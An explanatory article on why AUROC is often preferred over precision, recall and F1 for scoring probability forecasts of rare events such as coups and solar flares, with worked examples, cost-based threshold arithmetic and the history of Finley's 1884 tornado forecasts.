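# Choosing AUROC over precision, recall and F1 for forecasts that give event probabilities

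## Probability forecasts, hard labels and rare events

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 that states how likely an event is in a particular case, such as a coup in one country in one year or a large solar flare on one day. Someone other than the forecaster, such as a ministry, a hospital or a satellite operator, decides whether to act on it. Precision, recall and F1 are common ways to score forecasts against what happened, but they grade yes-or-no predictions, so someone must first convert every probability into a yes or a no. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no such conversion, because it measures how well the forecasts rank the cases where the event happened above the cases where it did not. Many evaluators of rare-event forecasts prefer AUROC for that reason. How strong that reason is depends on what the conversion involves and how people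 use the forecasts.

A case is one unit that gets a forecast, such as a country in a year or a patient on admission. The case is an event if the outcome happened and a non-event if it did not. A hard label is a plain yes or no, as opposed to a probability. Gneiting and Vogel (2019) also distinguish "hard" from "probabilistic" classifiers in *Evaluating Classifier Performance*, and their main example derives a probability from hard labels. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble of 50 weather simulations, each of which either produces rain at a given place tomorrow or does not. The probability of rain is the share of simulations that produce it.

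The base rate is the share of all cases that are events. The cutoff for calling an event rare is a convention. Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, call events extremely rare at base rates up to 1%, very rare from 1% to 5% and moderately rare from 5% to 10%. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward tested the method behind their coup forecasts for 2020 on the years 2010 to 2019. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* lists 18 coup attempts for that test, a base rate of 1.2%. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked the official US forecasts, which are issued daily as percentages. They found at least one solar flare of X class, the strongest, on 254 of 9,828 days, or 2.6%.

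Accuracy, the most obvious score for hard labels, is misleading when base rates are this low. It is the share of cases that the labels get right, so someone who never predicts an X-class flare is right on 97.4% of days.

### One forecaster, one threshold

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 cases are events, a base rate of 1%. Forecaster A sorts the cases into four groups and gives every case in a group the same probability.

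| A's forecast | Cases | Events | Non-events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 0.00125 | 8,000 | 10 | 7,990 |

A is calibrated because the share of events in every group equals the probability that A stated (for example, 40 of 200 is 20%). Even so, A never states a probability above 0.20. This is normal with rare events, because a forecaster seldom has grounds for saying that one is more likely than not.

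To turn these forecasts into hard labels, someone has to pick a threshold. A case with a forecast at or above the threshold raises an alarm, meaning it counts as a predicted event. If the threshold is 0.05, the 200 cases at 0.20 and the 800 cases at 0.05 raise alarms. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Event | Non-event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 hits | 920 false alarms | 1,000 |
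| No alarm | 20 misses | 8,980 correct rejections | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

These names come from weather forecasting. People in machine learning call the same four cells true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN), and *BlockGPT* (2025), a paper on rainfall prediction, prints both sets of names in one table. Four scores follow from the cells. Recall is the share of events that raised an alarm; other names for it are hit rate, sensitivity and true positive rate:

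$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

The false positive rate is the share of non-events that raised an alarm:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{920}{9{,}900} \approx 0.093$$

Precision is the share of alarms that were events:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{80}{1{,}000} = 0.08$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{160}{1{,}100} \approx 0.145$$

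A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so F1 is 0.145, while the ordinary average of 0.08 and 0.80 is 0.44. The false positive rate includes the correct rejections, by far the largest cell, but precision, recall and F1 do not.

Good forecasts of rare events have low precision at a low threshold. A's probabilities are exactly right in every group, yet at a threshold of 0.05 its precision is 0.08, so 92 of every 100 alarms are false. Alarms on randomly chosen cases would have a precision of 0.01, the base rate. Accuracy is even more misleading, because A's alarms at 0.05 give 90.6% correct labels, while never raising an alarm would give 99%.

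The terms "false alarm ratio" and "false alarm rate" are often confused, and writers shorten both to FAR. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that were false, or 1 minus precision, which is 0.92 here. The false alarm rate is usually the false positive rate, which is 0.093 here. Camporeale and Berger use FAR for the ratio, and Gneiting and Vogel use it for the rate.

### Why the user needs the probability

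Nothing in A's forecasts requires a threshold of 0.05. A lower threshold would catch more events but raise more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. According to LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a summary of student research on 150 countries, the choice depends on how the consequences of missing a coup compare with those of acting on a false alarm, which differs from one investor or policymaker to the next. *CERES* (2026) describes a food crisis warning system that reports probabilities rather than plain alerts because a false alarm could draw aid away from a real crisis, while a missed crisis could delay the response.

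A little arithmetic turns the user's costs into a threshold. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs $L$ units, and hits and correct rejections cost nothing. For a case with event probability $p$:

$$\text{expected cost of acting} = (1-p)\cdot 1, \qquad \text{expected cost of not acting} = p\cdot L$$

$$\text{act when } 1-p < pL, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

With $L = 19$ the threshold is 0.05, and with $L = 99$ it is 0.01. At the threshold, both choices have the same expected loss, so the user can make either one.

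The rule holds for A's numbers. A user with $L = 30$ has a threshold of about 0.03 and should act on the top 1,000 cases. The loss is then 920 from the false alarms plus 600 from the 20 misses, or 1,520, whereas acting on only the top 200 would give 160 plus 1,800, or 1,960. A user with $L = 10$ has a threshold of about 0.09 and should act on only the top 200, for a loss of 760 rather than the 1,120 from acting on the top 1,000. The two users are therefore right to treat the 800 cases at 0.05 differently, even though they have the same forecasts.

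In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a more general version of the rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. These costs can be in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Under the rule, people often act on an event that they do not expect to happen. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

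A threshold also implies how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, note that a threshold $\theta$ suits a user for whom a false alarm is $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times as bad as a miss. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, imagine a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The city is acting as if a needless cancellation were 1.5 times as bad as a storm during the display.

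All this assumes that the user can trust the stated probability, which is justified if the forecasts are calibrated. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, when a calibrated forecast is all someone knows about a case, no other way of using it has a lower expected cost than the cost-based threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 suits only a user with $L = 1$, for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy also weights the two errors equally. They used a language model to tally the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common one at two of the three. Camporeale and Berger call 0.5 the standard choice for a well-calibrated model and the one a typical user would make,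 since the US flare forecasters publish no alternative. They are probably right about the typical user, but calibration is no reason to prefer 0.5. The right threshold for a calibrated model depends on how bad a miss is for the user compared with a false alarm, and it could be far lower than 0.5 for an airline or a satellite operator worried about X-class flares.

Estimates of real users' costs vary widely. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses a slightly different set-up, in which protection costs the same whether or not the bad weather arrives, so the user should act when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. This is the same rule, because a miss costs the loss minus the cost of protection, which the user did not pay. Richardson collects values of that ratio from earlier studies: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying,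 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In terms of $L$, a miss is 7 times as bad as a false alarm for the road authority and 19 to 49 times as bad for the orchardist, so no single threshold suits both.

Richardson also measured what users lose when they get a hard label instead of a probability. The test used ECMWF forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast was useful only to users whose cost ratio lay between about 0.2 and 0.6, which excludes every user in the previous paragraph. The probability forecast, with each user choosing a threshold, was more valuable to all users and helped a much wider range of them. Part of that gain came from better information, since the probability was based on many simulations and the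 yes-or-no forecast on one. But applying any single threshold to the same probabilities for all users also lost much of their benefit, and that loss came entirely from the format.

Forecasters who publish hard labels must choose a threshold, and they may do so without considering how much harm false alarms and missed events would do to anyone using the forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a study that forecasts armed conflict, uses a threshold of 0.06 so that the number of predicted conflicts roughly matches the number in the last month of training data. That is a sensible way to draw a map, but it doesn't help an aid agency decide whether to send supplies to a place with a 4% risk.

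The cost rule assumes that each decision is separate from the rest and that the user can act as often as the rule requires. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied a case where the first assumption fails. If false alarms make people stop heeding warnings, the forecaster does better with a warning threshold above the cost-based one. Flores and colleagues observe that the second assumption fails for a hospital with a fixed number of intensive care beds. The hospital has to give the beds to the patients with the highest forecasts, so only the order of the forecasts matters.

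### Two more forecasters

Forecasters B and C forecast the same 10,000 cases as A. B ranks the cases exactly as A does but gives each one four times the probability that A does. C ranks them differently and divides them into three groups.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | 200 | 40 |
| B | 0.20 | 800 | 40 |
| B | 0.04 | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | 0.005 | 8,000 | 10 |
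| C | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 40/1,840 (about 0.022) | 1,840 | 40 |
| C | 10/8,060 (about 0.0012) | 8,060 | 10 |

C is calibrated, like A, and picks out a group of 100 cases in which half are events, a far higher rate than in any of A's groups. But C distinguishes less finely among the remaining cases. It gives about 2% to a block of 1,840 cases, where A separates cases at 5% from cases at 1%. All three forecasters have the same AUROC, but they are not equally good. A user who trusted B's forecast of 0.80 would expect 160 events in a group that had 40.

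## Scoring probability forecasts with precision, recall and F1

Forecaster B is worse than forecaster A, because B ranks the cases in the same order but states probabilities four times too high. Yet B has the higher F1 at a threshold of 0.5. None of A's forecasts reaches 0.5, so A raises no alarms and has an F1 of 0. B raises alarms on the 200 cases at 0.80, which include 40 of the 100 events, and has an F1 of 0.267.

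The case against using precision, recall and F1 on probability forecasts has four premises:

1. These scores need a threshold.
2. The right threshold depends on the user's costs, which the forecaster does not know.
3. The usual default of 0.5 fails for rare events, because an accurate forecaster may never state a probability that high.
4. A score at a fixed threshold can reward false probabilities.

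Precision, recall and F1 clearly need a threshold. The cost rule sets it at $1/(1+L)$, but a forecaster who publishes for airlines, satellite operators and the general public has no single $L$ to use. A and B illustrate the claims about 0.5 and false probabilities, which are less obvious.

### The default threshold of 0.5

Many events are much rarer than A's. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, counted 45 cases between March 2001 and March 2014 in which a national leader gained or lost power outside the rules, for example through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Their monthly data cover up to 168 countries, so there was roughly one event per 590 country-months. A country-month would need nearly 300 times the average risk to warrant a forecast of 0.5.

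When no forecast reaches the threshold, F1 is 0 regardless of how good the forecasts are. Precision is then 0 divided by 0, but the formula for F1 in terms of counts still gives 0. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every case the base rate of 1% would get the same score. This can happen even when the event is not rare. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on predicting from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years, which about a fifth of the people in the data did. One prompt never produced a forecast above 0.35, so it predicted no dementia cases at a threshold of 0.5. That prompt also ranked people poorly, with a mean AUROC of 0.563 where 0.5 is chance, but its F1 would have been 0 even if it had ranked every future patient above everyone else.

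### How a fixed threshold rewards false probabilities

B beats A at 0.5, but the result changes with the threshold.

| Threshold | A's alarms | A's F1 | B's alarms | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.267 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.267 | 1,000 | 0.145 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.145 | 1,000 | 0.145 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.086 | 2,000 | 0.086 |

Forecaster A scores higher at a threshold of 0.20, and the two forecasters tie at 0.05 and 0.01. An evaluator could therefore use the same forecasts to report that either forecaster is better, or that they are equally good, depending on the threshold.

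A fixed threshold can also give forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose A learns that the evaluator will use F1 at 0.5. A believes that its top 200 cases each have a 20% chance of being events, but reporting 20% gives an F1 of 0. Multiplying every forecast by any number from 2.5 to 5 raises the top group to at least 0.5, keeps the other groups below 0.5, and increases F1 to 0.267. B's forecasts are A's multiplied by 4. Proper scoring rules are designed to remove this incentive. A threshold of 0.20 doesn't create it for A, because A already has the highest F1 that its ranking allows, and quadrupling its forecasts would lower the score.

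### The threshold that gives the best F1

If 0.5 is a bad threshold, an evaluator might look for the one that maximizes F1. For calibrated forecasts, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this threshold is half the best F1 the forecaster can achieve.

The reason is easiest to see after rewriting F1. Hits plus false alarms make up all the alarms, and hits plus misses make up all the events, so

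$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{alarms}+\text{events}}$$

The number of events does not depend on the threshold. Now lower the threshold just enough to raise an alarm on one more case, whose event probability is $p$. The top of the fraction grows by $2p$ on average and the bottom grows by 1. This raises the fraction only if $2p$ is larger than the fraction already is, just as a new mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. The extra alarm therefore helps when

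$$2p > F_1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

To maximize F1, a forecaster should add alarms from the most probable case down, stopping when the next case has a probability below half of the F1 reached so far. Lipton and colleagues prove this by comparing F1 with and without a small band of forecasts, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

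A's forecasts fit the rule. Raising alarms on the top 200 cases gives an F1 of 80/300, or 0.267, and half of that is 0.133. The forecast probability is 0.20 for those cases, which is above 0.133, and 0.05 for the next 800, which is below it. Raising alarms on those 800 as well would add 80 to the numerator and 800 to the denominator, lowering F1 to 160/1,100, or 0.145.

Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated forecasts is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a forecaster who makes no errors. A threshold of 0.5 can still give the best F1 when the forecasts have a gap just below it. For example, C has a group at 0.50 and nothing else above about 0.022, so every threshold between those values gives the same 100 alarms and an F1 of 0.50.

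Under this rule, choosing the threshold by F1 also amounts to choosing a cost ratio, and the ratio changes with the quality of the forecaster. A threshold of 0.133 is right for a user with $L = 6.5$. C's best F1 is 0.50, so the matching threshold is 0.25, which is right for a user with $L = 3$. A changing ratio makes little sense, because a missed coup does the same damage however good the forecaster is. Lipton and colleagues contrast F1-based thresholds with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the cutoff depends only on the costs of the two errors. Parambath et al. (2014), in *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification*, describe maximizing F1 as a cost-based problem with unknown costs.

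The assumed ratio does limited harm for A, because A has so few groups. Raising alarms on the top 200 cases is the right choice for any user with $L$ between 4 and 19. But a user with $L = 30$ who followed F1 would have a loss of 1,960 instead of 1,520.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 also makes the decision about one case depend on the other cases in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 raises an alarm if it has the highest forecast in its batch. If the batch instead contains many cases at 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the same case raises no alarm. For coup forecasts, whether to warn about one country would depend on how risky the others are.

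When a forecaster has no information and gives every case the same forecast, the best F1 comes from raising an alarm on every case, however rare the event. If 100 of 10,000 cases are events, that means 10,000 alarms and an F1 of about 0.02. Lipton and colleagues saw something similar when they built a system to tag medical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose a threshold for each term to maximize the average F1 over terms. The system assigned certain very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

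### Correct rejections and the base rate

The formula for F1 doesn't include correct rejections. Adding 90,000 non-events with forecasts near 0 to the example leaves A's F1 at a threshold of 0.05 unchanged at 0.145, but lowers its false positive rate from 0.093 to 0.009. Leaving out correct rejections can be an advantage, because padding the data with easy non-events doesn't improve F1.

But F1 does change with the base rate, even when a forecaster separates events from non-events exactly as well as before. Suppose that there were 1,000 events instead of 100, spread over A's four groups in the same proportions, and the same 9,900 non-events. Alarms on A's top two groups would still catch 80% of events and 9.3% of non-events. The hits, however, would rise from 80 to 800 and the misses from 20 to 200, against an unchanged 920 false alarms:

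$$F_1 = \frac{1{,}600}{1{,}600+920+200} \approx 0.588$$

F1 has quadrupled because events became more common. F1 values from different countries, periods or hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless the base rates are similar.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists were arguing about these problems in the 1880s, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favorable for tornadoes. Each forecast usually covered eight hours.

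| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803). Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, still presents the same counts as a teaching example of how such scores behave.

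Finley's forecasts were useful. Tornadoes followed 28% of the warnings, against a base rate of 1.8%, and the warnings caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes. Compared with never warning, they avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, as most people at risk probably do. The percentage of correct forecasts weights the two errors equally, so never warning scores higher. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) cites Finley's case as an example of how a badly chosen score can encourage forecasters to issue forecasts they know are wrong.

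Gilbert's first replacement was closely related to F1. It divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives 28/123, or 0.228, for Finley. Later meteorologists reinvented it as the "threat score" and the "critical success index". F1 always rises and falls with it, and is 0.371 for Finley. Gilbert saw at once that the measure's value depends on whether the event is common or rare. For the "no tornado" forecasts in the same table it is 0.966, and F1 likewise rises to 0.983. Gilbert then subtracted the hits expected from random warnings, about 2 for tornadoes, from both the numerator and the denominator, and got 0.216 for both outcomes.

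In 1890 another critic, Nichols, argued that whether a warning is justified depends on the importance of the event as well as its likelihood: "the greater the importance the smaller need be the probability involved". Nichols added that users would benefit from knowing how certain a forecast was. According to Murphy, forecasters apparently did not begin to attach numbers to their uncertainty until 1906, so Finley's critics had only hard labels to work with. The table records results only for the warning standard that Finley used, so nobody can now work out how the forecasts would have done with a stricter or looser one.

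### F1 and AUROC in recent studies

*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts outcomes from activity logs in online learning software, still reports F1 at the default threshold of 0.5. It also reports AUROC, average precision and the Brier score, which need no threshold.

Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made AUROC the main score in *CLSGen*, which trains a language model to give a probability and a written explanation. They chose AUROC because it evaluates the raw probabilities without turning them into labels. They also reported precision, recall and F1 because one of the methods they compared, a prompt that asks only for a label such as "alive" or "death", gives no probability and so has no AUROC. They gave their own model's F1 at two thresholds, 0.5 and the value that maximized F1 on a separate development set.

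AUROC and F1 disagreed on one task, predicting from a hospital discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days. CLSGen had an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.746 for a method that asks a model without CLSGen's training for a label ten times and takes the majority. But that method had the higher F1, at 0.285 against 0.226 for CLSGen with a threshold of 0.5. Yoon and colleagues think the threshold is the likely reason. However, their tuned threshold closed only about a third of the gap, raising CLSGen's F1 to 0.246. Either the tuned threshold carried over badly to the test patients, or CLSGen is weaker than its AUROC suggests among the patients it ranks highest. On another task, checking claims about clinical trials, the tuned threshold did slightly worse than 0.5 on 394 test examples, with an F1 of 0.853 against 0.860. The development set for that task had only 316 examples.

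Hafsati and Loughzali (2026), in *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, trained models to predict, moment by moment, when a listener in a meeting is about to produce a backchannel, a short response such as "mm-hm" or "yeah". They chose AUROC mainly because of the low base rate, as only 1.65% of the moments they scored were positive. Across 19 training runs, the rankings by AUROC and by F1 at a tuned threshold had a correlation of 0.82, but one run ranked fifth by F1 and fifteenth by AUROC.

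Hafsati and Loughzali explain that the best threshold for F1 depends on roughly the top 2% of moments, while AUROC covers the whole ranking, so a run can be good at the top and poor lower down. This doesn't clearly favor AUROC, because a robot that says "mm-hm" only at its most confident moments needs the top of the ranking to be good, and F1 may be the better guide to that. But F1 differed by only 0.024 between the best and worst of the 19 runs, so fifth place on F1 may not mean much.

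Their stronger evidence against F1 comes from comparing listeners whose other meetings were in the training data with listeners the models had never encountered. F1, computed on whole backchannels, was 0.073 for the first group and 0.044 for the second, a statistically significant gap, but backchannels were also about 1.5 times as common in the first group. When Hafsati and Loughzali set the thresholds so that both groups had the same false alarm rate, the remaining difference in recall was not significant. The difference in AUROC was not significant either. The F1 gap alone could suggest that the models had learned the habits of particular people, but it is the same effect as in A's example with ten times as many events, at a more realistic size.

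### What a tuned threshold fixes

Tuning the threshold instead of fixing it at 0.5 removes part of the problem. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 with the right threshold. When A and B each get their own tuned threshold, both have an F1 of 0.267, so B no longer gains from exaggerating and A no longer scores 0.

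Tuned F1 cannot detect that B's probabilities are false. AUROC has the same weakness, but it needs no threshold. Tuning also does not account for how much each kind of error matters to the user.

Rare events also make threshold tuning unreliable. Lipton and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which a threshold looks best on the available data partly by luck. Their example is a forecaster with no information, for whom the right choice is to raise an alarm on every case. A threshold so high that it flags only one case will look better whenever that case is an event, and extra data does not make this less likely until the sample passes about $(1-b)/b^2$ cases, where $b$ is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that is 9,900 cases. For Beger and Ward's coup test the formula gives about 6,900 cases, and the test had about 1,500. Real forecasters have some information, so the danger for them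 is probably smaller, but a threshold tuned on 18 coup attempts still deserves little trust.

### Precision and recall for a known decision

Precision and recall are the right measures when the evaluator is judging one decision and knows the threshold at which someone will act. For the user with $L = 30$, A's recall, its precision and the number of events are enough to calculate the loss of 1,520. Reporting false probabilities does not help here. B's inflated forecasts would lead the same user to act on 2,000 cases, with 10 misses and 1,910 false alarms, for a higher loss of 2,210.

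F1 is still a poor way to combine precision and recall, even at the user's own threshold. At that threshold, C raises alarms on 100 cases and has an F1 of 0.50, more than three times A's 0.145. But C misses 50 events, and its loss is 1,550, slightly more than A's. Lipton and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall separately where possible, because the pair is more informative than F1 alone.

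## What AUROC measures and why it suits rare-event forecasts

An evaluator who doesn't know the user's threshold can plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, counted nearly 8,000 papers from 2017 that used ROC curves, up from fewer than 50 a year until 1990.

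### Drawing the curve

A's forecasts take only four values, so only four thresholds give different sets of alarms. A threshold above 0.20 gives no alarms at all.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 920 | 0.80 | 0.093 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 1,910 | 0.90 | 0.193 |
| 0.00125 | 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 1 |

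The false positive rate goes on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. A's curve starts at (0, 0), passes through (0.016, 0.40), (0.093, 0.80) and (0.193, 0.90), and ends at (1, 1). Straight lines connect the points. Gneiting and Vogel justify these lines by noting that a user can reach any point on them by choosing at random between two thresholds. For example, a user could raise alarms on all 200 cases at 0.20 and on a random half of the 800 cases at 0.05. On average this gives 60 hits and 540 false alarms, which is a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.055, halfway along the line between the points for 0.20 and 0.05.

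Alarms on randomly chosen cases catch the same share of events as of non-events, so random forecasts lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.5. A forecaster who ranked every event above every non-event would have a curve that goes straight up to (0, 1) and then across to (1, 1), with an area of 1.

A's curve starts steep and gets flatter after each point. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a ROC curve has this shape exactly when cases with higher forecasts are at least as likely to be events as cases with lower ones. A dent in the curve means some group of cases contained a smaller share of events than a group with lower forecasts. When there are few events, chance alone often produces dents.

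### Counting pairs

AUROC can also be defined without a curve, by pairing every event with every non-event. The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. A pair scores 1 point if the event has the higher forecast, half a point if the forecasts are equal and 0 if the non-event has the higher forecast. The table counts the points for each group of non-events.

| Forecast | Non-events | Events ranked above them | Events tied with them | Points per non-event | Points |
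|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 160 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 760 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 45,600 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 80 | 10 | 85 | 84,150 |
| 0.00125 | 7,990 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 759,050 |
| Total | 9,900 | | | | 892,000 |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{892{,}000}{990{,}000} \approx 0.901$$

For a randomly chosen event and non-event, A gives the event the higher forecast about 90% of the time, counting ties as half.

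The area under the curve is the same number because each row of the table is one slice of that area. Consider the 760 non-events at 0.05. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 moves the curve to the right by 760/9,900, and over that stretch recall rises from 0.40 to 0.80, so the average height is 0.60. The slice has an area of

$$\frac{760}{9{,}900} \times \frac{60}{100} = \frac{45{,}600}{990{,}000}$$

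which is the row's points divided by the number of pairs. The height at the left edge of the slice is the share of events ranked above these non-events, and the rise across the slice is the share tied with them. The sloping top cuts that rise in half, which is why ties count as half.

Statisticians call this pair count the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the connection to radiologists using one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans made 2,958 pairs, which scored 2,642 points. Dividing points by pairs gives 0.893, exactly the area under the reader's ROC curve. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had a slightly larger area, 0.911, because a five-point scale produces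 many ties. A's four groups also produce many ties, so A would probably get a higher AUROC if it could distinguish cases within them.

Gneiting and Vogel suggest calling an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong". This label describes only how well a forecast ranks cases. A's AUROC is in that range, even though most of its alarms at a threshold of 0.05 are false.

### No threshold and no fixed scale

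The pair count doesn't use a threshold, so it doesn't matter that A's probabilities never exceed 0.20, which gave it an F1 of 0 at the default threshold. Hanley and McNeil saw this as a way to separate how well a test discriminates from the decisions people make with it, which also depend on the base rate and on how serious each type of error is.

Evaluators lose this advantage if they convert the forecasts to hard labels before computing AUROC. With A's forecasts cut at 0.05, the ROC curve has only one point between its ends, and its area is the average of recall and 1 minus the false positive rate, or (0.80 + 0.907)/2 = 0.854. The area falls from 0.901 because the cut creates new ties. For example, the 40 events at 0.20 now tie with the 760 non-events at 0.05, which they used to rank above.

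AUROC also stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the forecasts, one that always turns a higher forecast into a higher number. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) give a short proof in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* If $h$ is strictly increasing, then $h(x) > h(y)$ exactly when $x > y$, and $h(x) = h(y)$ exactly when $x = y$, so every pair keeps its score. B's forecasts are A's multiplied by 4, so B also gets 892,000 points. The change must be strictly increasing because rounding 0.05 and 0.01 to the same number, for example, would create ties and lower the score.

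This property makes AUROC usable for forecasts that are not probabilities, such as an index of political instability from 0 to 100. It also means that AUROC can't distinguish A from B.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't treat all thresholds neutrally either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUROC equals accuracy averaged over a range of base rates, and that the forecaster's scores determine this range. The statistician David Hand has criticized AUROC for a similar reason.

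### When the base rate matters

Evaluators of rare events often choose AUROC because it doesn't depend on the base rate. This is true under a condition that people often leave out. Write $X_1$ for the forecast of a randomly chosen event and $X_0$ for the forecast of a randomly chosen non-event. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(X_1 > X_0) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(X_1 = X_0)$$

The base rate doesn't appear in this formula, so AUROC stays the same when the base rate changes, provided that the distributions of forecasts among events and among non-events don't change. Prati and Johari (2026) state the same condition in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*.

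The earlier example with ten times as many events meets the condition. Both the points and the pairs rise tenfold, so AUROC stays at 0.901, while F1 quadrupled. The condition also holds, apart from sampling error, when researchers keep every event but only a random tenth of the non-events, a common way to save work when events are rare.

AUROC generally changes when the base rate changes because the cases themselves have become riskier. Suppose the chance of an event doubles in each of A's groups, to 40%, 10%, 2% and 0.25%, while A's ranking stays the same. There are now 200 events, spread across the groups in the same proportions as before. But 40 of the 160 non-events in the top group have become events, as have 40 of the 760 in the next group, so fewer non-events have high forecasts and AUROC rises to 0.905.

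The size of this effect depends on the data. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) calculates it for 200,000 loans under a standard model in which a single constant sets the overall level of default risk. Changing the constant moved the default probability of a loan with a score of zero from about 23% to 62%, but changed the best achievable AUROC by only 0.0034. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports a larger effect in a simulation of medical risk models. The simulation set the strength of the predictors so that the patients' true risks had an AUROC of 0.80 at a base rate of 10%. When only the overall level of risk changed, to give base rates of 3% and 30%, that AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, a gap that could easily be mistaken for the difference between a good model and a mediocre one.

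When events are rare, AUROC hardly changes if the overall level of risk shifts. *Which Loans, Not How Many* shows that the distribution of forecasts among events stops depending on that level as events become very rare, because a shift then multiplies every case's probability by about the same factor and hardly changes the mix of events. The mix of non-events hardly changes either, since they are nearly all of the cases before and after the shift. Other changes in the mix of cases can still affect AUROC even when events are rare. For example, adding many easy non-events raises it.

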